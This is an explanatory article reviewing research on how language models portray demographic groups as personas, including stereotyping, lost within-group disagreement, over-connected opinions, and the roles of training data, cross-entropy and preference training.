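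Some of the human answers may also have come from chatbots. One of the researchers read eight of the 32 sets and judged that six of the 100 outsiders who wrote as nonbinary people had probably used a language model, compared with two of the 100 nonbinary members. For women, the numbers were eight outsiders and no members. These answers stayed in the data, and even a few could make the outsiders look more like the models, particularly on the two measures that use only the nearest human answer. The check did not cover White people or people with impaired vision, so the size of the problem for those groups is unknown.

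The result for nonbinary people is therefore less certain than the count suggests. But the pattern appears across four quite different models and several kinds of measure, so a few answers are very unlikely to account for all of it.

### Less variety, and partial remedies

Wang and colleagues also found that the models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every identity, model and measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three points on a five-point scale. When writing as nonbinary people, the models often wrote complaints about others ignoring their pronouns. Nonbinary people's own accounts were less uniform. One described using both "he" and "they" and called the matter "a bit complicated".

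Replacing the identity label with a name helped for some groups. Instead of asking for a Black man's view, the researchers told the model that it was Darnell Pierre. They reasoned that names appear beside text people wrote themselves more often than labels do. They tried two names each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. The answers for the two Black groups often moved closer to those of members but did not fully match them, and there were exceptions, such as Black men on Llama 2. The answers for White men and women improved less. A name also cannot indicate that someone is blind or nonbinary, and those were two of the three groups misportrayed most consistently.

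The other remedy was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. The researchers raised GPT-4's temperature from the default of 1.0 to 1.2 and then 1.4, where the text broke down into nonsense. The answers contained as many unusual words and phrases as people's only at 1.4, and even then they fell short on the three other measures of variety and did not include the missing opinions.

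A developer who only wants a wide range of answers may not need identity labels. Wang and colleagues asked models for reactions to three new scenarios, including an app for renting other people's personalities. They compared demographic labels with personality types, short invented biographies, political leanings and star signs. Every model could produce its widest range of answers without a label for race, gender, age or disability. Alternatives such as star signs are useful for varying the users in a training set, but they can't represent a community.

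### Personas from later models

The four models in these two studies date from 2023 or earlier and are now obsolete. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined three later ones: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. In the study, 126 Americans answered six questions about their average day, values, skills and hopes. Each model then answered the same questions as a counterpart to each person, once under each of four prompts, which produced 1,512 personas. The shortest prompt gave only the person's race, and the longest added age, gender, occupation, country of birth and relationship status.

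One participant, a Black woman in her early fifties who managed engineering projects, wrote about raising five children alone, volunteering as a patient advocate and spending too much time in doctors' offices. Given only her race, GPT-4o wrote about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. Given her full profile, it mentioned engineering but focused on resilience. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* notes that a real person might mention one or two such subjects but rarely all of them.

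To see whether this was typical, the researchers looked for words that distinguished each minority group's texts from the White group's. The models' Hispanic personas were distinguished by "abuela", "salsa" and "arroz", and their Asian personas by "immigrant", "heritage" and "kimchi". The words that distinguished the Asian participants included "math" and "anime", but also "patient", "goal" and "learning". Racial and cultural terms remained prominent in the models' texts even when the models had full profiles.

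The personas were also more cheerful than the participants. On a scale from −1 to 1, one program for rating emotional tone gave the Hispanic personas an average of 0.81 and the Hispanic participants 0.48. A developer who screens demonstrations for negative language would miss most of these stereotypes, because words like "vibrant" and "resilient" read as praise.

The models' texts also varied less within each group, and the size of the drop differed between groups. The table compares the average difference in meaning between texts from the same group, for personas whose prompts gave only a race.

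| Group | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| African American or Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 |

People in the five groups were about equally varied. The models' White personas came fairly close to that level of variety, while the Asian and American Indian personas were far more like one another. The variety scores are higher than the published formula allows, probably because of an extra scaling factor, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

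The comparison probably exaggerates the contrast, because every prompt told the models a race but the questions for people never mentioned one. A model told "You are a Hispanic woman" has a reason to bring up heritage that a person asked to describe an average day does not. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking both people and models directly about the identity. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues do show, more narrowly, that a model given a race tends to describe a whole life organised around it, which still matters for demonstrations.

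Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the caricature comes from the wording of the prompt in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. They used nine types of prompt to have five open models describe themselves as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender. As in *CoMPosT*, nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were the most caricatured, with more distinctive vocabulary and less variety. White personas also had clichés, including "blonde" and "yoga" for women and "beer" for men.

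Some errors were cruder. One model answered English prompts in another language 98.8% of the time when asked to think of a Hispanic person described by an explicit label. The problem almost disappeared when the prompts used surnames instead of labels.

Surnames also reduced stereotyped vocabulary in general, which supports Wang and colleagues' finding about names. So did presenting the identity through an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about race and gender. But some surnames common among Black Americans produced personas living in France, including a history enthusiast from Paris called Mr. Jeanbaptiste.

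The smallest model tested, OLMo-2-7B, wrote the most varied and least stereotyped descriptions, while Llama-3.3-70B, with ten times as many parameters, was among the worst. Lutz and colleagues had no human self-descriptions for comparison, so they could measure how strongly the models separated the groups but not how accurately. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a more capable generator will caricature less.

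### Exaggerated and shrunken differences in recent models

More recent studies mostly test survey answers, so they show whether models get the differences between groups right, but not whether they sound like outsiders. In *SimBench* (2025), every model tested predicted a specific demographic group's answers less accurately than the general population's on questions chosen because groups disagreed strongly about them. The drop ranged from 1.27 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 4.61 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The drop was smaller for gender and age than for demographic categories in general.

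Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about what goes wrong. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that demographics predicted answers more strongly in models than in people, and called the simulated population a caricature. With respondents grouped by country, this held for nearly all 32 combinations of question and country in two Claude models and the larger Llama model. On a 0-to-1 measure of how closely group and answer are linked, Claude Sonnet typically scored about 0.15 higher than real respondents.

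*Necessary for What?* (2026) reported that language models tended to understate differences between groups rather than exaggerate them. In two surveys, the typical model's differences were only about a fifth as large as the real ones. For three in ten real differences, a researcher relying on the models would have concluded that the groups were less than 5 percentage points apart. The models missed a difference between racial groups and reversed one between religious groups, but they overstated one between income groups. They reproduced differences in people's circumstances better than differences in their attitudes.

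The choice of questions and models may explain some of this, but the two findings are also compatible. Suppose islanders rate the ships at 40 out of 100 on average and mainlanders at 60, with a standard deviation of 25 in each group. If the groups are the same size, residence accounts for about 14% of the variation in ratings. Now suppose a generator's islanders average 48 and its mainlanders 52, with a standard deviation of only 2 in each group. The generator has made the groups too similar, shrinking the gap to a fifth of its real size. It has also made their members too predictable, because residence now accounts for half of the variation once almost all the disagreement within each group is gone.

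A developer needs to check both how much the examples differ between groups and how much they vary within each group. Checking only one could make a faulty set of examples look acceptable or lead the developer to choose the wrong fix.

Real information about individuals doesn't necessarily prevent exaggeration. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from real respondents' answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Each persona listed the person's background, ideology, party, vote, and the politicians and groups the person loved or hated. The researchers then had the personas rate both parties from 0 to 100, as the real respondents had done.

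The personas exaggerated the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one by 15 points. When they judged character, all the Democratic personas described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the Republican personas described Democrats the same way. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, but the more recent GPT-5.4 mini and two other models gave consistent results.

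Removing the lists of loves and hates brought the ratings into line with the survey. It did not change the judgments of character, which softened only after the researchers also removed the party label. No version of the persona matched all the human figures they checked. A developer who tuned a persona prompt until the answers to one survey question matched the human ones could easily leave the caricature in all the other answers.

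Michailidis and colleagues suggest that part of the problem comes from turning a survey into a persona. A questionnaire asks for opinions even on matters the respondent hardly cares about, and the prompt then turns every answer into an instruction. An islander who ticked "oppose" without caring much would become a persona who opposes the ships in every conversation. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" did not weaken the persona's politics at all.

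The distortion also appeared in interactions between personas. In a simulated social network, personas with full political profiles formed almost no ties across party lines, whereas 21.5% of the ties among American state legislators on Twitter crossed them. Demonstrations made by having personas talk to one another, as Liu and colleagues did for five countries, will probably show a similar effect wherever politics comes up.

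Prompting a model with people's own writing can also produce caricatures. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models imitated social media users. When the prompt gave only a user's political leaning, the replies were spread across the political spectrum regardless of that leaning. When it added the user's biography and past messages, the replies matched the user's politics more consistently but were also more extreme and toxic. A method that starts from a community's own posts, like the one He and colleagues applied to Reddit, therefore still needs a check on whether the generated examples are more extreme or toxic than the posts.

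## How much disagreement within the group do the examples lose?

The models in Wang and colleagues' study gave less varied answers than people for nearly every identity. Agreement with the majority, a common measure, can't be used to work out how much disagreement is lost because it isn't sensitive to disagreement.

### Three measures and what they miss

In the harbour question, 60% of islanders oppose the cruise ships and 40% favour them. Each no counts as 0 and each yes as 1. Suppose a generator writes 100 demonstrations, 90 against the ships and 10 for them.

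Modal match checks whether the examples and the group have the same most common answer. Here that answer is "no" for both, so the examples pass. They would also pass with 51 "no" answers or with 100.

Dispersion retention is the standard deviation of the examples divided by that of the human answers. For answers coded 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of yes answers. That gives √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49, for the islanders and √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.30, for the examples. The ratio is 0.61, so the examples lose about two-fifths of the spread.

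The third measure, the Wasserstein distance, is how far answers must move to turn one set into the other. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) explains it as effort, which grows with the share of answers that have to move and with the distance they travel. Thirty of every 100 examples would have to move one step, from no to yes, so the distance is 0.3. On a longer scale, the formula in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) does the same job:

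W = Σ |F(group) − F(examples)|

F is the share of answers at or below a given point on the scale, and the sum runs over all the points. In the harbour case, the shares are 0.6 and 0.9 at 0, and both are 1 at 1, which again gives 0.3.

| Examples (no–yes) | Modal match | Dispersion retention | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 90–10 | Yes | 0.61 | 0.3 |
| 100–0 | Yes | 0 | 0.4 |
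| 40–60 | No | 1 | 0.2 |

The last row shows that a set can be better on some measures and worse on another. The set with 40 refusals and 60 acceptances keeps all the spread and is closer to the islanders' answers than the 90–10 set, but it reverses the majority. A student that has to state the island's prevailing view would learn it correctly from the 90–10 set but not from the 40–60 set.

Averages can also hide the loss. If half the islanders chose 1 on a five-point scale and half chose 5, a generator that always answered 3 would match their average, but its dispersion retention would be 0 and its Wasserstein distance would be 2. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) therefore proposes checking the average and the spread separately within each part of a population.

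Two samples of people differ by chance, so some distance between the models' answers and the human ones is normal. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) estimated this chance difference by splitting a human sample in half. On a scale about belief in a just world, the halves were 0.05 apart, while the models' answers were 0.19 from the human ones on average. The models' distance ranged from about 0.04 to 0.36 depending on how the researchers set them up, so the best setups matched the human answers about as closely as the two halves matched each other.

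When models' responses are distributed very differently from people's, the reason is often that the models' responses vary too little. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had 11 models repeat experiments on business decisions. In one experiment, people's responses covered a wide range, while those of four strong models bunched on a few values. In some of the experiments, the mismatch in spread accounted for more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance between the models' responses and people's.

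Studies of flattening mostly measure the answers a model gives when it responds to a survey or writes a short text as someone else. They do not train a student model on those answers, so applying their findings to demonstrations is an inference. The inference is reasonable because a survey question paired with a model's answer is already a demonstration, and developers use similar persona prompts. But developers can also ask for opposing answers or discard repetitive ones, which could make a training set more varied than these studies suggest.

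### Personas built from 14,000 real people

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas, each from one real participant in the European Social Survey, with 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts the participant had reported: their country, nine details such as age, education and how well the household was coping on its income, and 21 ratings of personal values such as following traditions or caring for nature. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as that person, one question at a time.

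To see how far a profile determines an answer, the researchers fitted separate regressions for the people and for each model, predicting answers from the 31 facts. They tested each regression on participants it had not been fitted to. R² is the share of the variance in the answers that the regression predicts. Multiplying R² by the model's variance and dividing by the human variance puts people and models on the same scale, where 1 is all the variance in people's answers. The table gives averages over the 15 questions.

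| Variation in answers (all human variation = 1) | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained by the persona | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

A person's profile, meaning their background and values, explains less than a fifth of the variation in people's answers, because people with the same profile often disagree. The same profiles produce 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's.

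The square roots of the totals give a dispersion retention of roughly 0.93 for Gemini and 0.78 for GPT-5-mini. The bottom row shows that Gemini kept only about a third of the variation among people with similar profiles, even though it would seem to have lost very little by dispersion retention alone. GPT-5-mini kept less than a fifth of that variation.

An invented case shows how both can be true. Suppose the island has 60 fishermen and 40 shopkeepers, and in each occupation 60% oppose the ships and 40% support them. A generator that makes every fisherman say no and every shopkeeper say yes gets the island's totals right. It gets perfect scores on all three tests in the harbour table, but a developer who used its examples to train a student to answer as the island's fishermen would be using a unanimous set.

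The models' answers depended most on whichever value in the profile was closest in meaning to the question. When people were asked how personally responsible they felt for reducing climate change, their answers depended more on their country than on anything else in the profile. For GPT-5-mini, the persona's rating of caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation, compared with 25% for people. On whether children should above all learn obedience, the profile alone produced about 1.2 times as much variation in each model's answers as there was in all the human answers. The personas therefore disagreed with one another more than people did on this question, but their disagreement followed the differences specified in the prompt.

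Running the same prompt repeatedly restores little of the disagreement that is still missing. Suchecki and Florès put the questions to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas, and all three answers were identical 58% of the time. The variation between runs was 0.098 on the same scale, or 12% of the 0.808 that the profile leaves unexplained in people's answers.

The model's answers became less varied when it had less information. When the researchers removed the three most influential facts for each question, the share of answers going to the most common option rose from 45% to 55% on average. A prompt that contains only a group's name leaves out far more than three facts, so it may produce even less varied answers, although the experiment did not test this.

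Careless survey answers can make people look less predictable than they are, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between people and GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès tested this by assuming different amounts of error in the human answers. For a typical question, more than three-quarters of the human variation would have to be noise for people to be as predictable as the model, which is an implausibly large share.

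The setup may account for part of the result. Every prompt was in English and had the model role-play "a consumer". The personal values came last, just before the question, which may have given them extra weight. Neither model is among the strongest now available. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, but that would be a motive to report a more flattering result.

### Opinions that fit together too well

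People's opinions on different subjects are only loosely connected. An islander who opposes the ships may want a bigger clinic or a smaller one. If a generator links those opinions too closely, the split on each question can still be realistic even though the people it depicts are much simpler than real islanders.

Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns a set of answers contains. The ratio is (Σλ)² ÷ Σλ², where each λ is the amount of variation in one pattern, calculated from the correlations between questions. For two questions with a correlation of r, this simplifies to 2 ÷ (1 + r²). If opinions on the harbour and the clinic are unrelated, the ratio is 2. It falls to 1.6 if their correlation is 0.5, and to 1 if they are perfectly correlated.

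Across the 15 survey questions, people's answers had 9.67 effective dimensions, Gemini's 5.03 and GPT-5-mini's 5.31. The models' answers likely had fewer dimensions because the models drew on the same few values in the profile each time. They answered each question in a separate conversation, so they could not have matched their answers to earlier ones.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found the same fault in far more models. They compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, on 52 attitude questions. They studied constraint, the degree to which knowing one of a person's opinions lets you predict the others, and measured it in two ways. The first is the share of all variation carried by the single strongest pattern in the answers. The second, effective dependence, uses the determinant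 of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when all the answers are unrelated and falls to 0 when some can be predicted perfectly from the rest.

The models' personas showed substantially more constraint than real Americans, meaning that their opinions were more closely correlated with each other. Their answers overemphasised the strongest pattern and lacked the weaker ones that cut across it. Controlling for demographic traits reduced constraint far more in the models than in people, which suggests that the models' opinions are correlated largely because the same demographic details drive them.

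*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports a similar gap in psychological questionnaires. The typical correlation between two questions was 0.36 in the models' answers and 0.25 in the answers of the 100 people they were imitating. The strongest pattern accounted for 49% of the variation in the models' answers and 33% in the people's.

Political scientists have long known that people's opinions are only loosely connected to one another. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites Philip Converse's 1964 argument that strongly connected beliefs are found mostly among the politically engaged. A generator that connects opinions too strongly therefore makes everyone in the group sound like an activist. It is likely to leave out someone like the fisherman who wants the ships because he sells to restaurants, since that opinion conflicts with the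 rest of his profile.

A related test is whether every real person has a close match among the synthetic ones. Suchecki and Florès cite Kumagae and Kaneko's *Silicon samples match the answers but not the respondents* (2026), which applied this test to six models and two American surveys. All six models left some real respondents without a close match. In the main settings, the models did worse than a method that drew each answer separately from the human totals, ignoring every connection between opinions.

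### Disagreement in prose

Most demonstrations are written text, and survey answers do not show whether people's reasons for them vary. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, looked for missing viewpoints in book reviews. They took 100 books from the website Goodreads, with 1,500 human reviews of each, and had five models review the same books. The human reviews date from 2017 or earlier, so no chatbot wrote them.

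The method first uses software to split the reviews into sentences and group those with similar meanings into topics, such as a slow plot or a likeable heroine. It then represents each review by its mix of topics and sorts the reviews of a book into five groups with similar mixes, which Majer and colleagues call perspectives. For example, one reviewer might write mostly about the prose and another about how the ending made them feel, even if both mention the plot.

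When each review came from a different invented persona, Gemini 2.5's reviews covered 98% of the topics in the human reviews but only 34% of the perspectives. GPT-4.1 mini's reviews covered 66% of the topics and 50% of the perspectives. Across all models and prompts, coverage of perspectives ranged from 29% to 52%, while a separate set of human reviews covered 98%. The models' reviews of a book often fell into one or two of the five groups.

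In the island's case, ten model-written answers might all mention the fish, the rents, the crowds and the clinic, and give them the same weight. A developer who checked only whether each subject came up would conclude nothing was missing.

Dispersion retention in the star ratings gives a rough check on how much disagreement is lost. On a subset of ten books, the standard deviation of the human ratings was 1.30. The models' retention was between 0.27 and 0.66 with a plain prompt, and between 0.53 and 0.75 with varied personas. The personas increased the spread in all five models, though barely in one, but the models' ratings still varied less than the human ratings.

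The exact size of the gap in perspectives is uncertain. Majer and colleagues set aside 500 human reviews per book for comparison but generated only 100 for most books, which may have given the models fewer chances to produce a rare perspective. They also chose the number five, and by "perspective" they mean a pattern of emphasis rather than a position in a dispute. The models did not write as a named community either. The study shows that covering the topics does not guarantee variety in how people weigh them, but we cannot tell from it how much of a particular group's disagreement a set of demonstrations would lose.

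### Whose disagreement disappears

Flattening may not affect all groups equally. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024), GPT-3.5 wrote 52,000 texts about American men and women of four racial or ethnic groups. The texts were about 30 words each and included stories, biographies and social media profiles. The researchers measured how similar the texts about each group were to one another.

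Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.04 standard deviations. Lee and colleagues connect the pattern to psychological research showing that people also tend to see socially subordinate groups as more uniform than dominant ones.

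The model is obsolete, and the study had no human texts for comparison, so it shows which groups the model wrote about most uniformly but not how much less varied its texts were than human ones. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared three later models with human texts, and the White personas again came closest to human variety.

Persona prompts can also make a model's answers less accurate for small groups. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models the demographic details of real American survey respondents. Overall, this did not clearly improve the models' answers compared with using no persona. Answers to most questions barely changed, but a few questions and some under-represented subgroups accounted for a disproportionate share of the distortion.

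Results from the Netherlands were more even. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on members of a Dutch household panel. Accuracy was similar across genders, age groups and types of household. It depended more on how unusual a person's answers were, and was highest for common response patterns and lowest for rare ones. The group comparisons did not include race or ethnicity, so they do not contradict Lee and colleagues. The study suggests that models can fail to represent a member with unusual views in any group, including one they otherwise represent well.

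### What the models get right, and when it is enough

The same property that makes models lose individual differences also helps them reproduce group averages. Suchecki and Florès estimated the typical human answer for each profile. The models' answers correlated with it at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini), compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. But the models' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the particular people they were imitating. The models' answers resemble estimates of what a group member would probably think more than they resemble an actual member's answers.

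Such estimates can be useful. Suchecki and Florès describe a 2025 project by Maier and colleagues in which models wrote free-text reactions to new personal-care products and software converted the reactions to a five-point scale. Across 57 product surveys, the models' product rankings agreed with people's rankings almost as closely as people's rankings agreed with themselves, and the spread of answers was also realistic. This is strong evidence that flattening is not inevitable, although shoppers' interest in personal-care products may be easier to predict than a community's disputes.

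The Dutch study also found that information about respondents improved the match at the level of the group. Without it, GPT-5.4's answers were 0.53 from the human distribution on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. Background details reduced this distance to 0.38, and adding a summary of the person's earlier survey answers, with the most relevant ones quoted, reduced it to 0.31. The models still could not recover which respondents resembled one another. On a score where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and persona scored 0.011 or less on the main set of questions.

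The models' average answers can also be wrong. In Suchecki and Florès's study, they differed from the human average by about half a human standard deviation on a typical question. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns describe a system that came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their employer sells human survey data, so it benefits from such results. But the pattern makes sense, because training text contains many published polls about the president and very few about a harbour.

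Suchecki and Florès consider synthetic respondents suitable for exploring ideas, testing questionnaire wording and comparing broad segments of a population, but not for studying differences within a segment. After trying to reproduce the answers of 996 Americans, researchers at the recruitment platform Prolific similarly recommended simulation for exploratory work but not as a substitute for measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

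For demonstrations, how much this loss matters depends on what the student is supposed to do. If it only has to give the majority's answer, or to show that islanders are warier of the ships than mainlanders, examples that understate the disagreement may be good enough, provided that someone has checked the majority answer against real answers. A student that should reproduce the split needs examples that divide the way the group does, and one that should present every reasonable position needs at least some examples of the minority's views.

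The question about interest in politics shows how badly a generator can fail on all three. The most common human answer was "hardly interested", at 35%, and another 20% of people were "not at all interested". Gemini answered "quite interested" for 80% of its personas and GPT-5-mini for 89%, so both got even the most common answer wrong. Only 0.1% of the models' answers were "not at all interested". About 100 of 500 demonstrations collected from those participants would come from people with no interest in politics, whereas the most likely number among 500 written by these models is zero.

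## Where do the stereotypes and the narrowing come from?

Researchers have blamed the stereotypes and the narrowing on the text that models learn from, the loss function that training minimises, and the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant. The cause matters to a developer because switching generators won't remove a fault that comes from text all models share, but it might remove one that comes from a particular kind of post-training.

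### Text about a group and text by its members

Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to training text that rarely reveals its writers' demographic identity. An islander who complains online about the ferry doesn't usually mention that she is an islander, so a model has little chance to connect the complaint with the word "islander". The word turns up in travel articles, news reports and other people's arguments. A persona prompt that contains it therefore steers the model toward text about islanders, and Wang and colleagues argue that outsiders wrote at least as much of such text as group members did.

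If this is right, models should sound most like outsiders when they write as groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. Replacing the group's label with something that usually accompanies people's own writing, such as a name, should also make them sound less like outsiders.

The models most consistently misportrayed White people, people with impaired vision and nonbinary people, which fits the first prediction only loosely. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention being White because society treats it as the norm, and that outsiders often discuss the other two groups. But they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and it could fit many other lists of groups because it covers both groups that say little about themselves and groups that others discuss a lot. For example, outsiders also write a great deal about Black Americans, yet the models did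 not consistently misportray Black people.

The earlier experiments with names are better evidence, since names often worked better than labels. But names helped less with portrayals of White men and women, which does not fit the explanation well because the White persona showed the clearest misportrayal. Names may also work better for another reason, since an assistant told to speak as "a Black woman" may treat race as the point of the request, regardless of who wrote its training text.

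Wang and colleagues did not count how much of the text came from outsiders. Researchers could estimate this for Ai2's Olmo 3 models, whose training data is open, by sampling passages that name a group and estimating how many its members wrote. For now, outsiders' writing is a plausible explanation for the stereotypes. It explains the lost disagreement less well, since tourists, journalists and fisheries officials could easily disagree about an island.

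### What cross-entropy rewards

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to cross-entropy, the standard loss function for training models on text. They argue that it rewards a model for producing the more likely output and so discourages a wide range of answers.

Cross-entropy is the average of −log(probability) described earlier for supervised fine-tuning. Let p(y) be the share of people who give answer y, and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. Then

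cross-entropy = −Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how unpredictable people's answers are. Training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's answers from people's, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the whole distribution, including the minority's answers.

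The table shows the loss, in natural logarithms, for models that answer the harbour question when 60% of islanders say no and 40% say yes.

| Model's split (no–yes) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 60–40 | 0.673 |
| 50–50 | 0.693 |
| 90–10 | 0.984 |
| 99–1 | 1.848 |
| 100–0 | Infinite |

A model that always gives the most likely answer gets the worst possible score, and one that exaggerates the majority's share to 90% scores worse than a coin toss.

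*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) makes a related mistake by stating that the model with the lowest cross-entropy gives the average answer for each persona. The model with the lowest squared error does that. If islanders split evenly between 1 and 5 on a five-point scale, always answering 3 minimises squared error, but reproducing the split minimises cross-entropy.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses this property to derive a guarantee about variety, which it measures by the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. This probability is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for the islanders and 0.82 for a model that splits 90–10. The paper proves that the gap between the two probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the islanders' distribution of answers and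 the model's. A model whose loss is close enough to the minimum therefore cannot give answers that are much too uniform or much too varied.

A model trained on limited data may still be far from the minimum. Skobelev and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four small assistant models on real answers to three large surveys. Before the training, two answers from the same model were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as two people's answers, for three of the four models. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the typical match rate for all four models was within 10% of the human rate on every survey. Small training sets sometimes made the answers more repetitive. One model that began close to the human rate became more than twice as repetitive as people before it recovered.

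The matching probability does not show whether the answers are right, since a model that splits 40–60 on the harbour also scores 0.52. But the experiment shows that training with cross-entropy can restore variety when the training examples contain it.

Wang and colleagues could not have separated the effect of this loss from that of later training, because the four models they based their claim on had all been trained in both ways. They included Wizard Vicuna Uncensored to show that the faults occur without alignment training, but its developer had still trained it further on a filtered collection of answers. They suspected that alignment was why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave especially uniform answers.

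### How a reward can exaggerate a majority

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, often called instruction tuning. Many developers then train the model to earn a high reward, a score for how good each answer is, and add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the starting probability of answer y, π(y) its new probability, r(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the π that maximises

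Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. The derivative with respect to each π(y) must therefore equal the same constant, λ:

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β = λ

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Direct Preference Optimization has the same optimum, although it needs no separate reward model.

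The effect on disagreement depends on the reward. If every answer gets the same reward, the probabilities don't change. Suppose instead that more common answers get a higher reward, so that r(y) = a log π₀(y) for some positive a. The exponential then becomes π₀(y) raised to the power a/β, and the new probabilities are proportional to π₀(y) raised to the power 1 + a/β. Any power above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. The table shows the effect on a model that starts with the islanders' 60–40 split.

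| Power | Share of answers that are no | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.65 |
| 11 | 98.9% | 0.22 |

The minority's view never disappears completely, because the penalty leaves some probability on every answer the starting model could give. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also proves this. But at a power of 11, a developer who generates 100 demonstrations should expect about one yes.

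That power is realistic. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) analysed what happens when raters disagree about which answer is better. If 60% prefer no and 40% prefer yes, the standard method of fitting a reward sets the two rewards log(0.6/0.4) apart, which corresponds to a = 1. The power is then 11 when β is 0.1, and Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and the raters split 80–20, and the trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Without any penalty, even a 51–49 split leads to the majority's answer every time, according to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024).

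Rewards may also favour common answers even when nobody disagrees about the substance. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators in preference datasets systematically favour familiar text. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each answer in *Artificial Hivemind*, and found that reward models' scores agreed less well with people's ratings among answers that people considered about equally good. A reward model can therefore push training toward one of several answers that people like equally, although Jiang and colleagues did not test whether it is usually the most common one.

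The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real training may stop well short of it. We need measurements between training stages to find out how much variety models actually lose, and when.

### Where one family of models lost its variety

Ziaei made such measurements on the Tulu 3 models, which Ai2 built from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B base model and released at each stage of post-training. The models answered World Values Survey questions in the role of real respondents from 12 countries. Each persona was about 60 words long and described the respondent's age, gender, country, religion, trust in others and broad values. The test contained 10,000 respondent-question pairs. Ziaei calculated dispersion retention and Wasserstein distance for each question in each country, then averaged them.

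| Model | Exact matches with respondents | Dispersion retention | Five Western countries | Seven other countries | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
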